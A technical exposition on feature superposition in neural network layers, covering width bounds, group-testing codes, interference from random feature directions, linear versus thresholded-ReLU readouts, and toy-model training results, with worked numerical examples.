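If features are points and each interfering pair is joined by a link, Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of links that n points can have when every group of r points contains at least one link. The layout with the fewest links divides the points into r − 1 clusters of nearly equal size and links every pair within a cluster. This takes at least n²/(2r) − n/2 links, which equals 2kn when r = n/(4k + 1). Each interfering pair contributes at least one large entry to the table, which has n rows, so at least one row contains at least 2k large entries.

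The published theorem leaves the constant open, but the same steps show that a layer needs at least 388 dimensions for a million features, 20 of them active, and a tolerance of 0.5. Here r is 12,345, and an off-diagonal entry is large if its absolute value is above 0.025. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry, which is at least 0.5, raises this threshold to at most 0.05. By the simpler inequality, a table of 12,345 features with no large entry has rank at least 388, so in a layer of 387 dimensions or fewer, every group of 12,345 features contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem then gives more than 40 million such pairs, so some readout has 40 large overlaps, at least 20 of them with the same sign. When those 20 features are active together, they push the readout beyond its tolerance. Raising the entries to higher powers does not improve on 388 here, because a million features are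 too few for the gain to outweigh the loss.

At least 388 dimensions are necessary, and 103,156 suffice for random directions, but the formulas for the two bounds are closer than these numbers. Both grow with the square of k/ε, up to logarithms, and for k well below n they differ by a factor of about log k. That factor comes from the log(1/μ) in Alon's bound, and Alon left open whether it can be removed when n is large enough. It also appears in the results that Chawin and Haviv derived with the help of his bound in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025).

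### Conditions on the tolerance and on k

Alon's bound applies to the smaller tables only if ε/k is not too small compared with 1/√r. Garg and colleagues ensure this by requiring the tolerance ε to exceed √5·k^(3/2)/√n, or equivalently n to exceed 5k³/ε². With a million features, the tolerance must be above 0.2 if 20 are active, and a tolerance of 0.5 lets the theorem cover up to 36 active features. They consider this a mild restriction because they are mainly interested in k no larger than about log n.

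A layer with n dimensions can give each of n features its own dimension, so the necessary width never exceeds n, and a lower bound that grows with k² can hold only up to some value of k. The width that suffices with random directions also grows past n. For a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, it passes a million dimensions at 63 active features.

The argument also limits how large the tolerance ε can be. After each row is scaled to put ones on the diagonal, the other entries must be below 1/2, so ε must be less than k/(k + 2). For 20 active features, that allows tolerances up to 0.909. Shi and colleagues state the theorem more cautiously, for a fixed ε below 1/2 and a k that is at least 2 and at most of order log n. Above a tolerance of 1, no lower bound is possible, because a readout vector of zeros always outputs 0, which is within 1 of every feature value between −1 and 1.

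The bound describes the worst input for the worst-placed readout. In the proof, that readout fails when a particular set of k features is active, all of whose overlaps with the readout have the same sign. These features may hardly ever be active together.

### Superimposed codes

Coding theorists had encountered a similar trade-off long before in *group testing*. Suppose a laboratory has n samples, of which at most k are positive. It mixes the samples into pools and tests each pool, which tests positive if it contains at least one positive sample. If the laboratory has to choose all the pools in advance, it needs a design in which, for any k samples, every other sample is in at least one pool that contains none of them. This design is called a *superimposed code*, or a *k-disjunct* matrix. A sample is then positive exactly when all its pools test positive, because every negative sample is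 in at least one pool with no positive samples. According to *Lectures on Designing Screening Experiments* (2014), Kautz and Singleton introduced these codes in 1964 and developed ways to construct them.

Their best-known construction assigns each sample a different polynomial u + vs + ws², with arithmetic modulo the prime 101. There are 101³ = 1,030,301 such polynomials, enough for a million samples. Each pool corresponds to one value of s and one possible value of the polynomial, so there are 101² = 10,201 pools. Each sample goes into 101 pools, one for each s, chosen by the value of its polynomial at that s. Two different polynomials agree for at most two values of s, so two samples share at most two pools. Any 50 other samples therefore cover at most 100 of a sample's 101 pools, which makes the design 50-disjunct.

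The same design works as a layer of a network. Each pool becomes a dimension and each sample becomes a feature. A feature's direction has the entry 1/√101 in its own pools and 0 elsewhere, so all directions have length 1 and their overlaps lie between 0 and 2/101 (about 0.02). With 20 active features, the interference is at most 0.396, within the tolerance of 0.5. So 10,201 dimensions are enough for a million features, about a tenth of what the formula for random directions requires. Using only 81 of the 101 values of s reduces the width to 8,181 and keeps the interference below 0.495.

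If features are either off or on and a readout only has to detect them, the layer can be narrower still. No overlap in this design is negative, so other features cannot lower a readout, and the readout is at least 1 when its target is on. With 41 values of s, the readout is at most 40/41 when its target is off. A cut-off between 40/41 and 1 therefore detects every feature correctly in 4,141 dimensions, but the margin is thin enough that small deviations from the additive model would cause errors.

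The advantage over random directions disappears as n grows. According to *Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing* (2017), the number of pools in the Kautz–Singleton construction is of order k²(log n/log k)². For fixed k, this grows as (log n)², while the width for random directions grows only as log n.

D'yachkov and Rykov proved in 1982 that every k-disjunct design needs at least order (k²/log k) log n pools. This bound has the same form as the one for linear readouts, since log n and log(n/k) differ by at most a factor of two when k is below √n, but the proof is different. A short argument by Zoltán Füredi shows where the k² comes from, and it is easy to follow for a million samples and k = 20.

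Suppose that 440 pools were enough. Call a set of one or two pools *private* to a sample if that sample is the only one in every pool of the set. There are only 97,020 sets of one or two pools among 440, so most samples have no private set. Pick 21 samples that have none. Any two pools that contain one of these samples also share another sample, so 20 other samples are enough to cover any 40 of its pools. Because no 20 other samples may cover all of its pools, it must be in at least 41.

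If we take the 21 samples in order, the second must have at least 39 pools outside the first, because otherwise the first sample and 19 others could cover it. The third must have at least 37 pools outside the first two, and so on down to 1. Together the samples occupy at least 41 + 39 + … + 1 = 441 pools, which is more than are available. A 20-disjunct design for a million samples therefore needs at least 441 pools, not far from the 388 dimensions that linear readouts need by the argument above. Larger private sets give the general bound for larger n.

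Group-testing designs also work for linear readouts when any two samples share few pools, as in the polynomial construction. Being k-disjunct is not enough. Suppose one sample is in pools 1, 2 and 3, another in 1, 2 and 4, and a third in 1, 2 and 5. The last two do not cover the first, because neither is in pool 3. But if each sample becomes a direction of length 1, the last two each overlap the first by 2/3, and together they raise its readout to 4/3, more than the 1 that the first feature would produce alone. The laboratory can rule out the first sample from the negative result in pool 3, whereas the readout adds up all three pools with equal weight.

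The group-testing lower bound does not apply to linear readouts either. It covers pools where each sample is either in or out, but feature directions can have any real entries, and readout vectors can be chosen separately from them. Garg and colleagues therefore needed Alon's bound and Turán's theorem.

In group testing, the number of pools must grow almost quadratically with k, whatever decoder is used. If k − 1 positive samples cover another sample, making that sample positive changes none of the results, so nobody can tell from them whether it is positive. An activation vector, by contrast, adds its features' contributions instead of recording only whether any are present. One more active feature therefore does change the vector, and a width of order k log(n/k) is enough for a nonlinear decoder.

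## How linear readouts perform on typical inputs

The feature combinations behind the worst-case bounds may almost never occur, and someone who fits a probe usually wants to know how often it errs on the inputs the network receives. That error rate depends on how feature values vary across inputs and on whether the network's feature directions are arranged to suit that variation.

### Average error when features are uncorrelated

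Suppose the n feature values are uncorrelated and have the same variance. We can measure each value from its average, because a constant added to each readout can correct for the averages.

If the n feature directions span the d-dimensional layer, the sets of feature values that cancel out form a space of n − d dimensions. Any list of feature values is the sum of a part inside this space and a part perpendicular to it. The first part does not affect the activation vector. The second part has d dimensions, and the activation vector determines it exactly. The best linear readouts reproduce the second part and return zero for the first.

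Uncorrelated feature values with equal variance vary by the same amount along every direction in the n-dimensional space of feature values, including directions that mix features. Compressing them into d dimensions loses their components along n − d orthogonal directions, and a linear readout cannot estimate those components from what remains. The best linear readouts therefore have a total expected squared error of n − d times the variance of one feature. Shi and colleagues get the same figure from the rank of the table of responses.

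For the pentagon, the best readout vectors are the feature directions multiplied by 0.4. The readout for feature 1 gives 0.4 for its own feature, 0.124 for each neighbour and −0.324 for each non-neighbour. In units of one feature's variance, the shortfall of 0.6 on its own feature adds 0.36 to the squared error, and the other four features add 0.24. The total is 0.6 for each readout and 3 for all five, which equals n − d.

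Reading each feature along its own direction produces more than the minimum error. The response to the target is correct, but the squared overlaps of each readout add up to 2(0.309²) + 2(0.809²) = 1.5, so the five readouts have a total error of 7.5 variances. For any n evenly spread directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared dot products of one direction with all n directions, itself included, add up to n/d. Each readout's error is therefore n/d − 1 variances, and the total is (n/d)(n − d), which is n/d times the minimum. The error of 7.5 is larger than the 5 variances that result from ignoring the activation vector and always predicting each feature's average. Reading along the feature directions is worse than predicting the average in every evenly spread arrangement with more than twice as many features as dimensions.

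The drop from 7.5 to 3 comes entirely from shrinking the readout vectors, which does not help tell features apart. The readout along 0.4a1 with a cut-off of 0.2 makes the same detections as the readout along a1 with a cut-off of 0.5. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives an example with three directions 120 degrees apart. Shrinking the three readout vectors to a tenth or a twentieth of their length brings the largest overlap down to 0.05, far below the Welch bound of 0.5. Rescaling each readout so that it again responds with 1 to its own feature returns the largest overlap to 0.5.

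They also give the least interference possible under that condition. If the best unrestricted readout explains a share h of a feature's variance, then any readout that responds with 1 to the feature has squared overlaps with the other features that add up to at least 1/h − 1. For the pentagon, h is 0.4 and the minimum is 1.5. a1 reaches this minimum, so it is the best such readout.

The shares h add up to d, so on average the best linear readouts explain only d/n of each feature's variance. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, that is one eighth, however sparse the features are. But sparse features have little variance to explain. If each feature is either off (0) or on (1), and about 20 are on at a time, a feature is on for one input in 205 and has a variance of about 0.005. In an evenly spread layer, a readout along the feature's own direction has an expected squared error of 7 times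 that variance, or 0.034, for a typical error of 0.18. This error is large compared with how little the feature varies but small compared with the gap of 1 between absent and present, so a threshold may still detect the feature.

### Interference from random directions

A threshold's accuracy depends on how the overlaps of the active features add up. Suppose each feature's direction is an independent random unit vector and also serves as its readout vector. The squares of a direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the squared overlap between a readout vector and another feature's direction averages 1/d. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely.

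If k other features are active at value 1, the interference is the sum of k such overlaps. The overlaps partly cancel because their signs are random. Their variances add up to k/d, so the interference is typically about √(k/d). If all k overlaps had the same sign, the interference would grow in proportion to k instead. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the √(k/d) scale.

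With 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 20 active features, the interference on an absent feature has a standard deviation of √(20/512), or 0.198. If the interference is normally distributed, it exceeds a threshold of 0.5, or 2.53 standard deviations, about 0.57% of the time. There are 4,076 absent features, so about 23 of them cross the threshold on a typical input. Nearly all of the 20 active features also cross it, so more than half of the detections are false.

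A higher threshold is better here, because absent features outnumber active ones by 200 to 1. A wider layer helps even more:

| Dimensions | Threshold | Expected false detections | Expected misses among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.5 | 23 | 0.1 |
| 512 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 512 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.002 |

Halving the number of active features k to 10 has about the same effect on false detections as doubling the width d, because the size of the interference depends only on the ratio k/d.

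These counts vary between inputs, and the errors are not quite independent. Li and colleagues derive the exact distribution of the readouts when the feature directions have normally distributed entries. Given the activation vector, the readouts of absent features are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the vector's length divided by √d. A longer vector therefore increases the interference on every absent feature at once. In the example, the length typically varies by about 3%, and a vector 3% longer than usual gives about 29 false detections instead of 23.

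In the same example, mixtures that make an absent feature look fully active exist but are rare. For any one feature, the 20 others that overlap most with its readout vector would raise the readout above 2.5 if they were all active. But there are more than 10^53 ways to choose 20 features from 4,095, and almost none of them raise the readout nearly that much. On a random input, a particular absent feature has about a one in five million chance of reading 1 or more, as a fully active feature would. At least one absent feature does so on about one input in 1,200. So mixtures of other features can imitate every feature in this layer at ordinary feature values, but the objection that such mixtures hardly ever occur is correct, provided that which features are active has no particular relation to their directions.

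### A width proportional to k log n

Vompa turns this calculation into a guarantee for all n readouts at once. For random directions, he shows that the interference on any one readout exceeds ε in size with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). Multiplying by n bounds the chance that any readout fails. If that chance is to be at most δ, and the activation vector contains no noise, a sufficient width is

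d = (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

For a million features, 20 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the first factor is 160 and the logarithm is 19.11, which gives 3,059 dimensions. The worst-case formula for random directions gives 103,156 for the same values. Vompa's argument needs fewer dimensions because it limits only the sum of the overlaps instead of each one separately, which replaces k² with k.

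The bound slightly overestimates the width needed for random directions, which a normal approximation puts near 2,600. It grows slowly with the number of features. With the other settings unchanged, 4,096 features need 2,179 dimensions, and increasing the number of features to a million adds fewer than 900 dimensions. Allowing for noise increases the width much more. If Vompa's method reserves half of the tolerance for noise, leaving half for interference, the width quadruples to 12,233.

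The guarantee applies to a set of active features fixed before the directions are drawn at random. The active features can take any values between −1 and 1, as long as those values are independent of the directions. The 1% is the chance that this one set produces an error above the tolerance. The worst-case guarantee instead covers every set of k features in the same layer. A random layer with 3,059 dimensions doesn't meet that guarantee, because the 20 features with the largest overlaps for a given readout would together raise the readout by about 1.6, three times the tolerance.

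Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) had found the same trade-off in hyperdimensional computing, which uses long random vectors, in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*. They distinguish a codebook that decodes every small set correctly from one that decodes any single set, chosen in advance, with high probability. The second requirement is weaker, and it lets the number of active items grow in proportion to the width, up to a logarithmic factor. Vompa's version adds feature values of different sizes, which Thomas et al. treat as part of the vectors.

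A guarantee for one set also limits how often a stream of inputs fails. If the inputs are independent of the directions, at most 1% of them fail on average across possible draws of the layer. Some layers are worse than average, but at most one in ten can fail on 10% or more of the inputs, since otherwise the average would exceed 1%.

Vompa checked his calculations on simulated layers with 64 to 512 dimensions and 512 to 4,096 features. He ran 40,000 trials for each combination of width, feature count, tolerance and number of active features (2 to 24). In each trial, a random set of features was active, all with value 1, and there was no noise. To limit chance fluctuations, he compared failure rates only where at least 100 trials failed, which is a rate of at least 0.25%. As failures became rarer, the observed rate approached the one he had calculated from a normal approximation. This confirms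 the arithmetic for random directions but doesn't show whether trained networks have such directions, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

His formula gives a sufficient width, but Li and colleagues show that for a related task a width proportional to k log n is also necessary. They consider one thresholded unit for each pair of features. The unit adds the readouts of its two features and should respond only when both are active. With random directions, random active sets and a threshold of 1.5, the expected number of units that respond wrongly approaches zero once the width exceeds about 16k ln n. In narrower layers, it grows without limit. These constants hold when n and k are large and ln k is much smaller than ln n.

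Half that width is enough if the only requirement is that all units are probably correct. The two widths differ because units share readouts. One absent feature with an unusually high readout can cause errors in its pairs with many active features at once, so rare bad draws greatly raise the average number of errors. Choosing the best threshold lowers the two widths to about 4k ln n and 2k ln n because the more numerous cases need the larger margin, which is also why 0.7 worked better than 0.5 in the table.

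### How close trained directions are to random

Borobia and colleagues offer some evidence on the assumption that feature directions are random. They examined 40 released matrices of feature directions, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders. For each matrix, they calculated the lowest average squared overlap with other features that linear readouts can achieve while responding with 1 to their own features. Random directions came within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum, which is close to 1/d when features greatly outnumber dimensions. The released matrices were between 0.6% and 20% above it. In ten paired layers, sparse autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of the model stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess reflects what the model had learned.

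By this measure, trained directions look nearly random, but small differences matter when a readout applies a threshold. A 20% increase in the average squared overlap raises the typical interference by less than 10%, but in the example with 512 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, it would raise the number of false detections from 23 to about 43. The released matrices also do worse than random directions in the worst case. With enough active features, at least one feature cannot be separated from mixtures of the others by any linear readout, and each released matrix reaches this limit with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions do.

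An average over all pairs of features also hides what matters most here, which is whether the features that overlap are active together. Strong overlap between two features is harmless if they are never active together but can be very harmful if they always are. The overlap may instead help if the network has placed the features close together because they occur together.

### When co-occurring features help a readout

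Prieto and colleagues use R² to measure how well a decoder recovers a feature. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance, so perfect recovery gives 1 and always answering with the average gives 0. They define a set of features as in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with that of another feature in the set, and some decoder recovers all of them with an R² of at least 1 − ε. A feature in the set is in *linear superposition* if some linear decoder reaches that score for it, and in *non-linear superposition* if only non-linear decoders do. Because R² is an average over inputs, a feature can be in linear superposition on one collection of texts and in non-linear superposition on another, even when the feature directions are the same.

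When feature values are correlated, a linear decoder's error can be much lower than the n − d formula predicts. That formula assumes that the values vary equally in all directions, so the error is the same whichever n − d directions the layer discards. With correlated values, a network can represent features so that the layer discards the combinations that vary least. The error of the best linear readouts is then the variance of those combinations, which is zero if all the variation fits into d dimensions.

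In the pentagon, interference can make the readout exact. Suppose that on every input the five feature values, measured from their averages, are the dot products of a1 to a5 with some vector u in the plane. When u is (1, 0), the values are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The activation vector is then (2.5, 0), and the readout along 0.4a1 gives exactly 1. Feature 1 contributes only 0.4 of this, and interference contributes the other 0.6. The readout is also exact for every other u. Prieto and colleagues derive the general result that when the feature values vary in no more dimensions than the layer has, the interference on each feature is proportional to that feature's value and exactly makes up the difference between the value and the feature's own contribution.

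Their main experiment tests whether networks use this with real text. They listed the 10,000 most frequent words in the text collection WikiText-103, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each input records which of these words occur in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, so each feature is the presence of a word. They used about 1.6 million blocks for training and 180,000 for validation. The network compresses the 10,000 values into a much smaller layer, then reconstructs them by reading each word along its own direction, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero.

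A separately trained linear decoder recovered the twelve months with an R² of 0.98, even though no two months had perpendicular directions. The months are therefore in linear superposition. In a network with 800 dimensions, and with a cut-off of 0.5 for adequate recovery, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. More than half of the vocabulary was in neither group.

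A network can rely heavily on context to reconstruct a word. For example, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 on validation texts, but close to zero when each word was the only one in the input. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation texts that contained it. The figure was also 81% for "Christmas", and 100% for "mbar", a unit of air pressure that appears alongside words like "barometric". This kind of interference can also cause false alarms, because the same context sometimes occurs without the target word. The networks used a negative constant and the cut at zero to suppress these false alarms, which a purely linear readout can't do.

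Networks are more likely to use correlations when they have few dimensions for the number of features. In a smaller experiment with twelve features whose correlations formed a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the feature directions in a circle, as a linear network would. Networks with six to ten dimensions used pairs of opposite directions and relied on the cut at zero to remove the negative interference. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours using correlations, because a linear solution that follows them has squared lengths adding up to only d, the number of dimensions. Keeping n features apart and filtering out the interference takes directions of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about n.

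### Familiar and new combinations

The results for typical inputs make different demands on the data and on the network:

| Result | Feature values | Feature directions |
|---|---|---|
| Total error of n − d variances | Uncorrelated, with equal variance | Any that span the layer |
| Width of order k log n | Any active set of at most k features, with bounded values unrelated to the directions | Random and independent |
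| Near-exact linear recovery from context | Correlated, with nearly all variation in d dimensions | Arranged to match the correlations |

Under Vompa's assumptions, a new combination of features is no riskier for a linear readout than a familiar one, because the feature directions are random. New combinations are riskier when training has fitted the directions to the data, because the readout's accuracy then depends on features occurring together as they usually do. Prieto and colleagues note that interference lines up less well with the target on inputs whose correlations differ from those in training.

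In the pentagon, the readout along 0.4a1 is the only one with an R² of exactly 1 on the correlated inputs described above. If feature 1 rises to 1 while the other four features stay at their averages, this readout gives 0.4. If the other four instead take the values that usually accompany feature 1, while feature 1 stays at its average, it gives 0.6. No threshold can therefore detect feature 1 in the first case without also falsely detecting it in the second, and nothing in the original data would have revealed this problem.

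Prieto and colleagues' networks behave similarly. When a word is the only one in the input, its readout should be 1, but the readout is only 0.2 for "Christmas" and close to zero for "Beatles". Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a combination that a system might need to recover without the usual context.

Testing a probe on held-out texts from the same source doesn't establish that it can separate a feature from mixtures of other features, since those texts contain largely the same combinations in the same proportions. If a probe makes no errors on 10,000 such texts, its error rate on that kind of text is very probably below 0.03%. But a combination that occurs in one text in a million will most likely be missing from the test, and the probe may fail on it every time. Experiments that withhold some combinations during training, such as those of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, are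 a more direct test.

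## What a thresholded ReLU removes

Prieto and colleagues' networks suppressed false alarms by adding a negative constant to each readout and replacing negative results with zero. A unit that does this is a *thresholded ReLU*. ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit", the usual name for the function max(0, r), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With readout vector b, threshold t and scaling factor g, the unit's output is

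g · max(0, b·x − t)

Only the cut to zero removes interference. The dot product removes none, and the subtraction lowers every response by the same amount. In a trained network, the subtraction is a negative *bias*, a constant that the unit adds to its readout. If the target is absent, the whole response is interference, and the cut removes it if it is no larger than t, which includes all negative interference. If the target is present and its response exceeds t, the cut changes nothing, so both positive and negative interference remain in the output.

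The subtraction also takes t away from the true signal. A scaling factor of 1/(1 − t) restores a feature with value 1, but it magnifies any interference that got through, and it doesn't fully restore weaker values. With no interference, a feature at value v comes out as (v − t)/(1 − t), or as zero if v is below t. For a threshold of 0.3, the scaling factor is 1.43:

| Target | Interference | Readout | After subtraction | After the cut | After rescaling |
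|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absent | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Present at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Present at 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Present at 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 |

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of superposition has one dimension and two features, with directions +1 and −1, so the activation is x = z1 − z2. Shi and colleagues analyze this case when each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The activation is 1 when only feature 1 is on, −1 when only feature 2 is on, and 0 when both or neither are on.

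The best linear readout for feature 1, including a constant, is x/2 + p. Each feature contributes half of the variance of x, and a linear readout can't separate the two contributions, so it explains half of feature 1's variance at every p. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because feature 2 disturbs the readout whenever it is on and becomes rarer only as fast as feature 1 does.

The ReLU decoder uses max(0, x) for feature 1 and max(0, −x) for feature 2, with no threshold. It is exact on three of the four patterns. The error arises when both features are on, because x is then 0 and both read as absent. This happens with probability p² and produces a squared error of 1 for each feature. A feature's variance is p(1 − p), so the share of variance that the decoder explains is

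1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This share is 94.7% when each feature is on 5% of the time, and 99% when each is on 1% of the time. If each is on more than a third of the time, the share is below one half and the linear readout does better.

The remaining error comes from a collision, since x is 0 both when the two features are off and when they are both on. A better decoder would gain almost nothing, because the best it can do when x is 0 is output the small probability that both features are on. At p = 5%, the best possible decoder explains 94.75% of the variance, and the ReLU decoder explains 94.74%.

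With linear readouts, sharing the dimension between the two features does not reduce the total error. That error is one feature's variance, the same as if feature 1 had the dimension to itself and the decoder always output the mean for feature 2. With the ReLU decoder, the total error is 2p², which is smaller than that variance when p is below 1/3.

A ReLU without a threshold also works for three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, since every overlap is −0.5. Shi and colleagues point out that it recovers a single active feature exactly at any positive value. If two features are active at value 1, the absent third still reads as zero, but the two active ones read as 0.5 each, because the ReLU doesn't remove interference on active features. If all three are active at the same value, their directions cancel and all three read as zero.

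### The pentagon decoder

The pentagon also has positive overlaps, so its decoder needs a threshold. When one feature is on at value 1, its neighbours' readouts are 0.309, and this is the smallest threshold that reduces them to zero. The scaling factor is 1/(1 − 0.309) = 1.447. Three kinds of input show what the decoder does:

| Active features, at value 1 | Readouts of features 1 to 5 | Outputs for features 1 to 5 |
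|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 and 5 (non-neighbours) | 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5, 0.191 | 0.447, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

By symmetry, the decoder is exact on all six on/off inputs with at most one active feature. On the five pairs of neighbours, it detects the right features but overestimates both by 0.447. On the five pairs of non-neighbours, it misses both active features and detects the absent feature whose direction lies between theirs. For example, when features 2 and 5 are active, it outputs 0 for both and 0.447 for feature 1.

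How much these failures matter depends on how often two features are active together. If each of the five features is independently active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 2.3% have more. The next table gives the share of variance explained, averaged over the five features. It includes a layout with two pairs of opposite directions, one pair in each dimension. The fifth feature has no direction in this layout, so the decoder outputs that feature's average value.

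| Chance that a feature is on | Pentagon, best linear readouts | Two opposite pairs, ReLU | Pentagon, threshold 0.309 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 60% | 52% |
| 10% | 40% | 71% | 75% |
| 5% | 40% | 76% | 87% |

The threshold of 0.309 suits inputs with one active feature but is too high when several are often active. At an activation rate of 20%, setting the threshold to zero and shrinking the outputs by 17% makes the pentagon perform as well as the pairs.

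*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* calls a set of on/off features "ReLU-linearly represented" if the combined error across all the features, after a ReLU, is small on average across inputs. Features can meet this definition even if the decoder always fails on a particular pair, provided the pair is rare.

### When a threshold can work

A threshold detects a feature without error only if the readout's largest response when the feature is absent is below its smallest response when the feature is present. Any threshold between those two values then works. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), which examines readouts that a ReLU has cut to zero, states this condition for finite sets of inputs and adds that a bias can't reverse the order of two responses. A ReLU can't reverse that order either, so it doesn't detect features any better than a linear readout with a cut-off.

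The pentagon's readouts meet this condition when only one feature is on at a time, but not when any two can be on together. Non-neighbouring pairs cause the failure, since neighbouring pairs leave the gap between 0.309 and 1 unchanged.

A unit that outputs zero may still have had a useful readout before thresholding. For example, when features 2 and 5 are both on, each has a readout of 0.191, which distinguishes the input from one with no active features. A threshold of 0.1 would let these readouts through, but it would also let through each feature's readout of 0.309 when only a neighbour is on. *Hidden not Deleted* likewise found that raising the bias again recovered useful but incomplete discrimination, and that recovery was weaker when other features were active.

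In larger layers, the condition depends on the most extreme readouts. In the earlier example, 20 of 4,096 features with random directions are active at value 1. With 512 dimensions, the highest readout among the absent features is typically about 0.71 and the lowest among the active ones about 0.64, so on a typical input no threshold separates them. With 1,024 dimensions, the figures are about 0.50 and 0.75, so a threshold between those values typically separates them.

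Many networks also rescale the activation vector to a fixed length before the next layer reads it. Vompa notes that this changes signal and interference by the same factor, so it doesn't affect whether some threshold can separate active from absent features on a given input. Rescaling does make it easier for one fixed threshold to work for many inputs. If the vector has length √d and the directions are random, the interference on an absent feature has a standard deviation of about 1 however many features are active. An active feature's response is about √(d/k) when k features are active. In 512 dimensions, that is about 10 with five active features and 5 with twenty, so a threshold of 3.5 works in both cases.

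### What the first toy networks learned

Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can produce such arrangements. Their networks compressed n feature values into d numbers, read each feature back along its own direction and added a bias. One version then applied a ReLU, while a linear version did not. Each feature value was zero with a probability called the *sparsity*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They trained the networks to minimize the squared error, weighted by an importance assigned to each feature.

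In the first experiment, each network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network represented only the five most important features at every level of sparsity. The ReLU network did the same when all features were always active, but as sparsity rose, it represented more features than it had dimensions. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, usually as pairs pointing in opposite directions. At higher sparsity, the more important features also shared dimensions, and other geometric arrangements appeared. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

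Elhage and colleagues studied a network with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. At zero sparsity, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it arranged the top four as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. One would expect this order from the table of explained variances, although that table assumes on/off values and equal importance.

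They explain this by splitting the training loss by the number of active features. At high sparsity, nearly all inputs have one active feature or none. When no feature is active, only a positive bias causes an error. When one feature is active, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it adds no error, and a negative bias can make small positive interference negative so that the ReLU removes it too. In the linear network, interference of either sign adds to the loss, and this increase is larger than the reduction from representing the extra features.

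The trained pentagons had a slight negative bias and directions longer than 1, which together serve as the threshold and the scaling factor. The model uses the same vector to write a feature and read it back, so lengthening every direction to 1.203 multiplies each readout by 1.203², or 1.447. Adding a bias of −0.447 then gives exactly the pentagon decoder above. Making one of the five features much rarer than the others caused the pentagon to collapse into two opposite pairs, and the rare feature lost its direction.

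Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent two features in one dimension. They varied how often the features were active and made the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first, training ten networks at each setting. The networks either ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or represented the two features in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

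### Wider layers, other losses and other activations

The toy networks of 2022 were small, and their regular shapes depend on a few vectors fitting together. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same ReLU model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow networks represented only some of the features and gave the rest vectors of almost zero length, even though all the features had identical statistics. The networks always represented more features than they had dimensions, and wider networks represented more of them, until every feature had a direction. The width at which this happens is of order k log(n/k), close to the k log n required to detect features with random directions on typical inputs.

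Above that width, Guo and colleagues derive an average squared error per feature of about

2σ²k² ln(n/k) / (nd)

where σ² is the variance of the values that active features take. They confirmed in trained networks that the error falls roughly as 1/d and grows a little more slowly than k². The factor σ² shows what the threshold costs. With so many absent features, the threshold must be roughly √(2 ln(n/k)) standard deviations of the interference, or about 3.3 in this case. Rescaling can compensate for the subtraction at one value, but if active values vary, it leaves weak ones too low and strong ones too high. If all active features had the same value, this part of the error would vanish.

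When some features were active more often than others, the networks represented the frequent ones first and gave them longer direction vectors. Representing every feature then required a wider layer, but the total error was lower.

All of this depends on training with squared error over all features. If the loss counted only errors on active features, interference on absent ones would not increase it, and even a linear network could benefit from superposition. For instance, when only one pentagon feature is active, a linear readout along its own direction is exact.

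A penalty that grows faster than the square of the error has a different effect, because it weights one large error more heavily than many small ones. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) tests this in networks with 50 ReLU neurons and 100 features, where the task is to output each sparse input value if it is positive and zero otherwise. According to Shi and colleagues, networks trained on squared error handled half of the features and dropped the rest, while networks trained on errors raised to the fourth power handled all 100. In the latter, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features, but the outputs were on average only about 0.81 times as steep as they should have been.

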